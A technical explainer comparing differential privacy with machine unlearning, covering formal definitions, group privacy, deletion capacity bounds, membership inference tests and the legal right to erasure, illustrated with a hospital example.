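# Differential privacy and the removal of training data: why noise complicates unlearning experiments

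## What do differential privacy and data deletion each promise?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding one record to a collection, or removing one, hardly changes the chance of any particular result of a computation on that collection. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been part of its training. Researchers modelled the formal definition of unlearning on that of DP, so the two definitions are much alike. But they cover different records at different times, and methods for DP and unlearning add random noise in different places.

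### The records and the request

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable weights. A training algorithm changes the weights in small steps until the model's outputs fit the training data, a collection of examples. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records to spot tumours in scans, and 50 of the patients later ask it to delete their records. Those 50 records are the forget set, and the other 9,950 are the retain set. Deleting the 50 files from a disk does not change the model's weights, which still reflect those records. If the hospital trains again from scratch on only the retain set, it gets the retrained model. Researchers use the retrained model as the standard for judging removal methods that need less computation.

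The usual reason for such a request is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent, subject to five exceptions. This is one of the data rights that people use most often, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The French data protection regulator, CNIL, says in *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) that the right also applies to AI models unless they count as anonymous, and that organisations should consider retraining a model where the burden is not disproportionate.

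Retraining without the deleted data removes its influence completely, and an organisation can collect several deletion requests and handle them in one run. But retraining a large model still takes a lot of computation. Huang and Canonne (2023) point out in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that the organisation also has to keep the whole training set indefinitely, where a data breach could expose it. Unlearning methods start from the existing model and try to reach nearly the same result as retraining, using far less computation.

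A model retrained without a patient's scan may still classify that scan correctly, because thousands of similar scans remain in the training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a memorisation score that Feldman introduced in 2020: the probability that a model predicts a record's label correctly when the record was in training, minus the probability when it was not. The score is close to zero for an ordinary record. It is high for a picture of a cat labelled "chair", since a model can give that answer only if it was trained on that picture. Unlearning removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this aim "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, but the formal definitions in the privacy literature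 use "unlearning" for the narrower aim.

### Differential privacy

Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, give the standard definition. Let M be a randomised training algorithm, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such D, D′ and S,

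Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The presence of one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 7.4 at ε = 2. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the same limits apply to a fall in probability.

The δ is an allowance added after the multiplication, and it should be well below one divided by the number of records. An algorithm that picks one of its n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes someone's data.

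The definition requires M to be random. A deterministic algorithm yields exactly one model from each dataset, so if removing a record changed the weights at all, that model's probability would fall from one to zero. Authors differ on what "differ in one record" means. Pillutla and colleagues replace one record with another by default, while others add or remove one, which is the more natural convention for studying deletion. Replacing a record is a removal followed by an addition, so ε values under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

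In deep learning, the usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient training. At every step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each record, which is the direction in which that record pushes the weights. It clips each gradient to a maximum length, then adds random noise to their sum (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*). Clipping limits how far any one record can push the weights, and the noise hides a push of that size.

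### What counts as one record

The guarantee depends on the privacy unit, which is what counts as "one record". The unit can be a single training example, a stretch of text, or everything one person contributed. The same ε can protect a person well or badly depending on this choice. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, notes that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss the choice of unit.

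*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained under a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The team packed documents into sequences of that length, so a long document could fill several sequences and several short ones could share one. The sampling could also draw the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. Someone whose writing fills forty sequences therefore has a weaker guarantee for the writing as a whole. Units that cover all of a person's data are closer to what most people would understand by privacy, though *How to DP-fy Your Data* warns that even these can fail to protect a secret in text, depending on how the secret has spread.

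### Unlearning

In the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning that Triantafillou and colleagues take from work by Neel and others in 2021, A is the training algorithm, D the full training set, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. U receives the trained model A(D), the forget set and the data, and returns a changed model. D∖F is the retain set. For every D, F and S, both of these must hold:

Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ,

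Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ S] + δ.

If 3% of retrained models have some property, such as giving a confident diagnosis for one particular deleted patient, then at ε = 1, ignoring δ, between about 1.1% and 8.2% of unlearned models may have it. The definition compares probabilities because training runs with different random seeds produce different weights, so there is no single retrained model for an unlearned one to match. Retraining itself satisfies both inequalities with ε = δ = 0. Unlearning with ε or δ above zero is called approximate unlearning, or certified unlearning when a proof backs the values.

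Sekhari and colleagues (2021) gave a second version of the definition, which Huang and Canonne use. It compares training on everything and then unlearning F with training on the retain set and then running the unlearning method with an empty request. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, adopt this version because the comparison with plain retraining generally needs randomness in the training algorithm, and much training has none. However, a method that overwrites all the weights with random numbers satisfies this version perfectly, since both runs end with random weights from the same distribution. The definition is therefore only useful together with a requirement that the model still works, so Huang and Canonne count how many records a method can remove before the error rises past a set limit.

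### The two guarantees side by side

If the hospital had trained its model with DP, the guarantee would have covered all 10,000 patients from the start, without the hospital needing to know which 50 would later ask for deletion. An unlearning guarantee applies only after a request arrives, and it concerns the influence of the 50 records in that request. According to Benarroch and colleagues, DP certifies an algorithm in advance, uniformly over all datasets and all points, whereas unlearning deals with one trained model and one request after the fact. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) distinguishes the two by scope, with DP concerning leakage from any of the training data and unlearning concerning the influence of specific points.

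Differential privacy and certified unlearning also impose their burdens at different times. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, against 39.8% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. Every user of VaultGemma gets the less accurate model, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Benarroch and colleagues point out that when training is deterministic, certified unlearning imposes a burden only when someone requests a deletion.

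Differential privacy does not erase stored data, so a thief who breaks into the server gets the raw records however private the model is. Its guarantee for one record is also weaker for 50 records together, under a rule called group privacy.

### Membership inference

Both guarantees are statements about probabilities that nobody can determine by inspecting a finished model. The common practical test is a membership inference attack, which tries to work out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026), a study of attacks on image generators, describes the test as a game. One player trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over a training record or a fresh one from the same source. The other player queries the model, computes a score for the record, such as how well the model reconstructs it, and says "member" if the score passes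 a threshold.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Researchers often report the TPR at 1% FPR because an attacker who names a few people with near certainty does more harm than one who does slightly better than chance on everybody. An average over all records would hide this difference.

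DP limits this rate directly, and the proof takes two steps. Let D contain the record and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of models on which the attack answers "member". The TPR is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the FPR is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition of DP gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

At ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an FPR of 1%, the limit on the true positive rate is 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker who wrongly accuses 10 people can correctly identify at most about 27. This limit holds for any attack, however much computing power it uses, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the attack works. The unlearning inequalities have the same form, so the same substitution limits any test for telling an unlearned model from a retrained one.

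Exchanging D and D′ gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR), which is the tighter one when ε is large. Pradhan and colleagues state the two limits together. An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when both hold for every possible test, a result that *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) expresses in terms of false alarms and missed detections.

The limit loosens quickly. Do and Alabi trained image generators on 1,000 face photographs, once without DP and three times with DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵, and ran five attacks on each. The table compares the attack results with the theoretical limit.

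| Privacy budget ε | Ceiling on TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR among the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 1.4% |
| no DP | none | 22.4% |

At ε = 10 the theorem rules out almost nothing, yet the attacks did little better than guessing. The theorem's bound has to hold for the most vulnerable record and for an attacker who might know every other record in the dataset, while these attackers could only query the model. Do and Alabi conclude that DP-SGD remains a complete defence here. That seems too strong for ε = 10, where the evidence of protection comes from five attacks on one small dataset and a better attack could succeed. At ε = 1 the protection comes from the theorem and holds against any attack.

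### Four places for noise

Papers on differential privacy and on unlearning use "noise" for random changes made at four different points, and a result about noise at one point may not hold for noise at the others.

1. Noise can go into the records before training, so that the training algorithm only ever works with altered inputs or labels.
2. Noise can go into the gradients during training, as in DP-SGD, while the records themselves stay as they were.
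3. Noise can go into the weights at unlearning time, as in the method of Benarroch and colleagues, which adds it during a few extra training steps on the retain set.
4. Noise can go into the copy of the forget set that the unlearning method receives, after the model has already trained on the clean originals.

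## Does a differentially private model already satisfy a deletion request?

A differentially private model already satisfies a request to delete a single record. If a hospital trained its model with DP and one patient asks for deletion, the hospital can leave the model unchanged, because it already meets the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning with the ε and δ of its training. The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. How many deletions it can cover depends mostly on the number of weights in the model and on whether the hospital kept anything besides the model.

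### One record

The proof takes one substitution. Let the unlearning method U ignore the request and return the model unchanged, so that U(A(D), F, D) = A(D). When the forget set F holds one record, D and D∖F differ in one record, and DP gives

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ,

along with the same inequality with D and D∖F exchanged. These are the two unlearning inequalities. The version of the definition that runs the method on an empty request leads to the same place, since a method that ignores every request also ignores an empty one. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, call this approach "lazy" differential privacy.

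Suppose one in a thousand models retrained without the picture of a cat labelled "chair" would call it a chair. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, at most 2.7 in a thousand models trained with the picture will do so. The picture has left almost no trace, so there is almost nothing to remove. The guarantee is weaker when retrained models disagree about the answer. The two inequalities allow the probability of an answer to differ by up to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) with and without the record, which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 46 at ε = 1. In the worst case at ε = 1, a model gives some answer 27% of the time without the record and 73% of the time with it. That still satisfies the definition, so whether the hospital has "deleted" the record in any ordinary sense depends on how small ε is.

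Two conditions apply. The DP guarantee has to use the add-or-remove convention, because the replacement convention compares the model with one trained on a substitute record, and deletion leaves no substitute. The hospital also has to leave the record out of any later training. It may compress the model or fine-tune it on other patients' scans, since post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee. Huang and Canonne proved the corresponding rule for unlearning methods that store nothing about the data. If the hospital fine-tunes on the deleted scan without DP, the guarantee no longer covers that scan.

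### Several records

Now let k patients ask. Remove their records one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from D to D∖F in which each differs from the next by one record. DP applies at every link. The first link gives a factor e^ε and an allowance δ. The second multiplies everything by e^ε again, including the first δ, and adds another δ. After k links,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

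Under group privacy, the exponent grows in proportion to k, the number of records, so the factor grows exponentially. The allowance δ grows nearly as fast, and the table starts it at 10⁻⁶ for one record.

| Records deleted | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Allowance at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 1 | Allowance at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 | 2.7 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.000002 | 7.4 | 0.000004 |
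| 5 | 1.6 | 0.000006 | 148 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.00002 | 22,026 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 148 | 0.0014 | 5 × 10²¹ | over 1 |

With a factor of 22,026, a trait found in one of every 22,000 retrained models could appear in every model the hospital might have released. Ten copies of the mislabelled cat could therefore teach a model to answer "chair" without breaking its guarantee at ε = 1. At that ε, the allowance passes 1 at the fifteenth record, after which the inequality holds for any two models and gives no protection. To cover its 50 patients with a total ε of 1, the hospital would have to train at ε = 0.02 per record.

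Some of this loss comes from loose accounting. Huang and Canonne track the guarantee with zero-concentrated DP, a variant suited to Gaussian noise that measures the strength of the guarantee with a single number, ρ. For k records, ρ becomes k²ρ. A guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to ρ of about 0.017. For ten deleted records, converting back gives ε of about 11.6 with δ still at 10⁻⁶, whereas the simple rule gave ε = 10 with δ at 0.013. The finer accounting keeps δ small, but a factor of e^11.6 is as useless to a patient as the simple rule's factor of 22,026.

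Spreading the requests over time doesn't strengthen the guarantee either. Huang and Canonne proved that k successive requests, handled by a method that stores nothing, add up to kε, with the same growth in δ. So the first patient to leave gets a stronger guarantee than the fiftieth. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, call this difference artificial when the requests are independent. They would compare each result with what would have happened if only that person had never joined and all other departures had stayed the same. Under that standard, a DP model gives every patient the same ε however many have already left, provided that its training guarantee covers the largest group of records that any one request removes.

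The standard fails when requests depend on one another, as when everyone in an organisation leaves together. Benarroch and colleagues tested this by planting a user whose data was 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image. They ran their pipeline 1,024 times with the user and 1,024 times without, then attacked the resulting models and scored the attack on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. Their certificate allowed a score of up to 0.30. The attack scored 0.15 when they deleted the user in one request, but 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when they split the deletion into two, four and eight requests and certified each separately. Their method adds noise at deletion time, but the cause is the same as in the table above, which is that guaranteeing each part separately does not guarantee the whole. For an ordinary writer's data, the attack stayed close to chance in every split, and the certificate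 is loose for typical users.

### How many deletions a private model can absorb

The hospital can cover a larger group by adding more noise in training. The noise makes the model worse, so the practical limit is the number of deletions the hospital can promise while keeping the model useful. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines this limit as the deletion capacity. In the definition, a model is trained on n records drawn from some source, an adversary chooses the worst m records to delete, and the unlearning method is run. The excess error is the resulting model's average loss on new data minus the loss of the best model of the same kind. The deletion capacity is the largest m for which the excess error stays, on average, within a set limit α. The paper fixes α at 0.01, and Huang and Canonne let it vary.

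For an organisation that keeps only the model, the capacity is, up to constants,

m ≈ nεα / √(d · log(1/δ)),

where d is the number of weights. The formula comes from a short calculation. A known private training algorithm has an excess error of about 1/√n + √d/(ρn), where its zero-concentrated guarantee is ρ²/2. Covering m records at a total budget of (ε, δ) forces ρ down to about ε/(m√log(1/δ)). Substituting that value turns the second term into m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn), and setting it equal to α gives the capacity. The √d is there because the algorithm adds noise to every weight, and the length of a random vector grows with the square root of its number of entries.

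With a million records, ε = 1, α = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives about 135 deletions for a model with 10,000 weights and 13 for a model with a million. The number falls to one at around 180 million weights and to 0.4, or effectively none, at a billion. The constants depend on the loss function and could change these figures considerably, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

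Sekhari and colleagues had already shown that a method of this kind can handle at least roughly this many deletions, up to logarithmic factors, and that it cannot handle even one when n is below about √d/ε. Huang and Canonne closed the gap between the two results by finding a simple linear loss function for which no method that stores only the model can beat the formula. Their proof takes an existing limit on how accurately a private algorithm can estimate averages in d dimensions and extends it from one record to m. This extension is unusual because a limit for one record does not generally imply a proportionate limit for m. It works here because the loss is linear.

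All of this assumes a convex loss, one whose graph over the weights is a single bowl with no separate valleys. Logistic regression has such a loss, but neural networks do not. When the loss is strongly convex, meaning the bowl curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, √α replaces α, and the same example allows about 600 deletions at 10,000 weights. The figure for a billion weights is not a proven upper or lower limit for language models, but it suggests that a DP guarantee for single records is unlikely to cover many deletions in a model of that size unless the training set is enormous.

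### Why stored information helps

Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a model that is just the average of n numbers. If the organisation keeps the average and the count, it can recover the total, subtract the deleted values, and divide by the new count. This gives exactly the result of retraining, with ε = δ = 0 and no noise. A differentially private average, by contrast, needs enough noise to hide any possible deletion, because the noise is added before anyone knows whose data will be deleted.

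Even exact removal can reduce accuracy. If 1,000 people each flip a coin, 500 get heads, and 100 of those 500 withdraw, the share of heads drops from 0.5 to 0.44, although the coin has not changed. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some problems no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and remain accurate, even if it can use every remaining record.

For models with convex losses, their method stores the Hessian, a d × d table that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. When a request arrives, the method uses the table to estimate where the minimum would lie without the deleted records, moves the weights there, and adds a little noise to cover the remaining error. Deleting m of n records shifts the minimum by roughly m/n, while the correction leaves an error of order m²/n². For 1,000 deletions out of a million, those are 0.001 and 0.000001. The smaller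 error requires much less noise, so the capacity rises to about n√ε/(d log(1/δ))^(1/4). At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 19 times the capacity under DP for 10,000 weights and 340 times for a billion.

The drawback is the storage the table requires. For 10,000 weights, it has 100 million entries and fits on a laptop. For a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries and takes up about four exabytes at four bytes each. Huang and Canonne study methods that store nothing because a stored training set could be breached, and that risk extends to the table.

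An organisation that keeps the retained records can reach a still higher capacity. Allouah and colleagues continue training from the old weights on the retain set, add a small amount of noise, and reach a capacity of about n√α for strongly convex losses, which does not depend on d. In the running example that is about 220,000 records, compared with 600 for DP. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, found an error in that paper's accuracy analysis and corrected the bound, which still gives a capacity of this order. The table shows their results for the main approaches, giving the excess error that deletion adds, up to constants and logarithms, for δ = 0. The last column is for 1,000 deletions out of a million records, with 10,000 weights and ε = 1.

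| Method | Kept besides the model | Error added by m deletions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP training, no update | nothing | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 100 |
| Hessian correction | d × d table | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0001 |
| Further training from the old weights | retained records | (m/n)² | 0.000001 |
| Retraining from scratch | retained records | (m/n)² | 0.000001 |
| Best possible method | all records | (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000001 |

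An added error of 100 makes the model useless. DP looks worse here than in the earlier formula because the comparison sets δ to zero, which raises the error of private training by a factor of about √d. Regehr and colleagues proved that a positive δ does not help unlearning, and they count this as a real difference between the two guarantees.

In their last row, the exponential saving appears only once ε is about as large as d, the number of weights. For a model with 10,000 weights, that means an ε of about 10,000, which protects nobody. At any ε small enough to give useful privacy, retraining from scratch is already as accurate as unlearning can be, so other methods can save only time or storage. The argument for this limit uses datasets whose informative records can all be deleted in one request. After that deletion, the remaining data look the same in every case, so the model must be the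 same too.

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) also finds that worst-case unlearning cannot fundamentally improve on DP when nothing is stored, but needs less noise when the full data is available. Regehr and colleagues leave open the best accuracy possible with limited storage, which is the situation most organisations are in, and the case of non-convex losses.

### Methods that see only the model and the forget set

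Many practical unlearning methods fall between these extremes. They receive only the trained model and the records to forget. A common one trains the model to increase its loss on those records. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (October 2026) that such methods cannot always work.

A simple learner illustrates their argument. Suppose a model stores only the lowest blood reading that doctors have labelled as positive, and treats everything above it as positive. Clinic A has positive readings of 40, 45 and 60, and clinic B has 40, 90 and 95, so both models store 40. If the patient with the reading of 40 asks for deletion, retraining would give 45 at clinic A and 90 at clinic B. A method that sees only the model and the deleted record receives the same inputs at both clinics, so it must behave the same way at both and cannot produce a result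 close to both 45 and 90.

The general theorem extends this to N datasets that all produce the same model but lead to widely separated models after the same deletion. Because the method must use one output distribution for all N targets, ε must be at least about log N, or 4.6 for a hundred datasets. Closeness here is measured by Rényi divergence, which is related to the (ε, δ) scale. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws the widest possible gap between two classes, the retrained models can lie arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε covers all datasets, even when the request is for a single record and the method may add noise.

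The theorem depends on the learner and does not rule out every method of this kind. A learner that hid a full copy of the training data in its weights could serve any request. Radić and colleagues therefore also ask how much a model must memorise. In their version of the threshold learner, with n records drawn from N possible values, the ordinary model carries log(N/n) bits of information about its data. To support requests of up to m records, it must carry on the order of m times as much. With a thousand or so possible values per record, the ordinary model carries about 10 bits, while one that supports requests of up to a hundred records must carry roughly 1,000. They also construct data on which ridge regression, a common way of fitting a line, produces coefficients that are all zero and so carry no information, while supporting single deletions requires an amount proportional to the size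 of the dataset.

A DP learner avoids this problem by learning little from each record. If both clinics trained with a small ε, removing one reading would hardly change the distribution of either model. Both clinics start from the same distribution, so the two retrained models cannot be far apart, and leaving the model unchanged is close enough to both. The drawback is that the threshold is too noisy to depend on any one reading. A method with access to only the forget set can therefore work if the model learned very little from each record, or if it stored a great deal about all of them. Ordinary training guarantees neither, which may be part of why such methods succeed in some experiments and fail in others. Radić and colleagues have not yet applied their bounds to large neural networks.

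### The accuracy cost of relying on DP alone

Benarroch and colleagues measured what happens when DP training is the only deletion policy. They used 279,306 images of digits handwritten by 2,480 people and trained a logistic regression on features from a fixed image network. Each deletion request covers everything one writer contributed, up to 134 images. They set ε to 0.5 and δ to one divided by the number of images.

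Without differential privacy, the model classified 88.4% of test digits correctly. Adding enough noise to protect the writer with the most images lowered accuracy to 76.6%, which about doubled the error rate. Limiting each writer to 34 images allowed less noise but discarded 70% of the data, and accuracy was 79.6%. Retraining after 100 deletions gave 88.3%, while a method that adds noise only when a deletion request arrives averaged 87.4% with about a quarter of the computation.

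This is a small model with a convex loss, and the gap will differ elsewhere. VaultGemma's scores on general knowledge questions dropped far more, though its training protected single sequences, not whole people. Huang and Canonne do not recommend adopting DP only for deletion. In their view, an organisation that needs DP anyway gets some unlearning as a by-product, and their formula measures how much.

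### One person, many units

The one-record result covers one record as the training defined it, which for VaultGemma was a sequence of text, at ε = 2. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most 7.4% of people whose writing fills one sequence. Group privacy raises that limit to 55% for two sequences and over 99% for three. At thirteen sequences, perhaps 10,000 words, the simple group-privacy rule gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. Repetition can weaken the guarantee for a short letter in a similar way. If the letter was drawn seven times, the most that the sampling allowed, ε rises to 14.

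These are upper bounds, and real attacks often fall well short of them. The engineers who trained the model may also be able to compute a tighter bound for groups from their own records of the noise. But if a company answered a prolific author's request by pointing to "ε = 2", it would be quoting a guarantee that covers only about 800 words. The remedy is to define the guarantee per person, as Benarroch and colleagues did with their writers. Under the simple rule, ε = 0.5 for 134 images amounts to less than 0.004 per image, which partly explains the accuracy they lost.

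### Removing records and removing a concept

A request can also concern a whole concept rather than a set of named records. A hospital may want its model to stop recognising a certain kind of tumour because the diagnoses behind it were wrong, or a developer may want a language model to lose its knowledge of how to make a weapon. Triantafillou and colleagues define this aim as matching a model trained without any of the records that show the behaviour. Removing records, by contrast, means matching a model trained without only the few examples in the forget set.

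They illustrate the difference between removing records and removing a concept with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. Perfectly removing those three records leaves the model able to recognise circles, because many others remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Removing the concept "circle or star" makes it get all circles and stars wrong. The two aims coincide only when the forget set contains every example of the concept, and in practice nobody may be able to list them all.

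DP gives almost no help with removing knowledge that many records share, because it is designed to let a model learn that knowledge while hiding what any one record adds. If 400 scans show the tumour, group privacy at ε = 0.1 per scan gives a total ε of 40, which is too weak to stop the model from learning to recognise the tumour, which is what it was trained to do. A DP model can therefore satisfy a request to remove one scan without any change and still need a great deal of work to remove the diagnosis.

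### What the law makes of a small ε

The hospital still has to delete the stored scan and its backups, whatever the value of ε. It has to take the same care with by-products such as a stored Hessian, which includes a contribution from every record used to compute it.

European law sets no value of ε for the model. The French regulator interprets the right to erasure as covering an AI model unless the model counts as anonymous, so the legal question is whether a small ε can make it anonymous. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board left national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely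 to use. The opinion mentions DP as one technique that can support a claim of anonymity, but gives no threshold for ε.

The Board's test concerns the chance that personal data comes out of a model, while ε limits how much that chance can change when one unit of data is added or removed, so neither standard converts directly into the other. A model with a very small ε per document could still repeat a person's home address if a thousand training documents contained it. An organisation that wanted to rely on ε would have to state the privacy unit, show that it covers everything the model learned about a person, and probably support the claim with attack tests.

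In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement requiring a photo storage company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from that data. Sekhari and colleagues describe the order as potentially a landmark. Under such an order, a company could not keep a model by arguing that each user had little influence on it.

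Benarroch and colleagues raise a further objection that applies at any value of ε. Under DP, the organisation changes nothing in response to a deletion request, which they think might be unacceptable where the request rests on a person's say over their own data. Someone who withdraws consent may want the organisation to act, even if it can prove that no action was necessary.

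## Is a deletion guarantee enough without differential privacy?

A deletion guarantee does not keep people's data private by itself. Unlearning guarantees are about how closely one updated model matches one retrained model, so they do not limit what someone can learn by comparing several models. They also cover only the forget set, and the people who stay in the training data can end up more exposed than before. Both problems remain even if the model's owner retrains from scratch after every deletion request.

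### Comparing the models before and after a deletion

Suppose the hospital publishes the average blood reading of 100 patients, which is 50.0. One patient leaves, and the hospital recomputes the average over the other 99 and publishes 49.8. Anyone who saw both averages can work out that the first total was 5,000 and the second 4,930.2, so the missing reading was 69.8. The second average is exactly what retraining gives, yet the deletion exposed a reading that nobody could have worked out from the first average alone.

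The definition of unlearning does not prevent this attack because it covers only the second release, and 49.8 alone reveals nothing about the patient who left. DP protects the patient when it covers both releases. If readings cannot exceed 100 and the hospital adds the standard amount of noise to each total at ε = 1, the subtraction gives 69.8 plus or minus about 200, which is useless to an attacker. If a hospital trained with DP and leaves its model unchanged, there is no second model to compare.

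Retraining with DP after every deletion request weakens the privacy guarantee for people who stay, because their records go into every new model and the privacy budgets add up. If the first model and ten retrainings each use ε = 1, a patient whose records were in all of them has a total ε of 11 under basic composition. A patient who left at the first request contributed only to the first model and still has ε = 1.

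In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2023) leave comparisons of this kind out of their analysis, arguing that the right to erasure does not cover information published before the request. That may be a fair interpretation of the law, but it does little to help the patient whose reading is now public.

Comparing a model before and after deletion can also expose people who never requested deletion. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker requests the deletion of 5% of the training images and queries the model before and after a full retraining. For each photograph being tested, the attacker measures how much the model's confidence in the correct label has changed. Confidence barely changes for the retained images, because both models have memorised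 them, and changes more for images that neither model has seen.

On an even mix of retained and unseen images, this attack was right 94% of the time with ResNet-18, a common network. With only one of the two models, it was right 84% to 86% of the time. Retraining cut the network's accuracy on unseen images from 81% to 67%. That is a surprisingly large drop for losing 5% of the data, and it probably made the attack easier. On photographs of house numbers, though, retraining cut accuracy by less than one point, and comparing the two models still raised the attack's success rate from 70% to 82%. DP-SGD reduced the attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 network to 53%, close to guessing, but the network lost 33 points of accuracy.

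### When one person's deletion depends on another's data

An attacker who never sees the first model can still learn about a deleted record if other people see that model before deciding whether to have their own records deleted. An example with two patients illustrates Chourasia and Shah's argument. Ana's record is 1 if she tested positive for a hereditary condition and 0 if she did not. Her brother Ben's record is 2.

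1. The hospital publishes the sum of the two records, which is 3 if Ana tested positive and 2 if she did not.
2. Ben reads the sum. If it is 3, he worries that the family's condition is now public and withdraws his record. If it is 2, he stays.
3. Ana withdraws her record in either case.
4. The hospital recomputes the sum from whatever remains. It gets 0 if Ana tested positive, because Ben has gone too, and 2 if she did not.

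Someone who sees only the last number, and knows how Ben would react, learns Ana's result. The hospital has retrained perfectly on data that no longer contains her record, but the presence or absence of Ben's record in that data still reveals her result. The unlearning definition does not rule out this leak because it compares the hospital's output with retraining on the retain set, and here the retain set depends on Ana's result.

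Chourasia and Shah describe a more realistic version, in which a published model reveals that one person was in the training data and many members of that person's group then ask for deletion. The next model reflects the group less, which reveals that the person belonged to it. Chourasia and Shah also prove that, for one specially built algorithm, an attacker who designs the requests can identify the record deleted at step i from a single later model with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is over 99% at the tenth step. This holds even though every update matches retraining exactly. The theorem covers a worst case, and nobody has measured how strongly real deletion requests depend on what earlier models revealed.

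Unlearning methods can also leak deleted records through the data they store, even when people's deletion requests are independent. Some methods keep partial computations, such as a Hessian, to speed up later deletions. If these still include a deleted record, each new model can reveal a few bits of it while staying within the stated ε, and a long series of models can reveal the whole record.

In the remedy that Chourasia and Shah propose, the organisation gives every record still in the data a DP guarantee, ε_dp, and each deleted record a separate and usually tighter bound, ε_dd. The deletion bound requires the updated model to be hard to tell apart from some model produced without the deleted record or any requests that the record influenced. That comparison model need not be the retrained one. The organisation must also keep no hidden state between updates.

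DP for the remaining records protects deleted ones because it limits how far anyone's decision can depend on them. If the hospital had published its first sum at ε = 0.1, Ana's result could have changed the probability of Ben leaving by a factor of at most 1.1, so his absence would reveal very little. For requests that depend on p earlier models, Chourasia and Shah prove a total bound of

ε_dd + p · ε_dp.

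They measure these ε values with Rényi divergence, as Radić and colleagues do. With ε_dd = 0.1 and ε_dp = 0.5, the total is 0.6 when people have reacted to one earlier model and 5.1 when they have reacted to ten. The protection therefore weakens as an organisation publishes more models.

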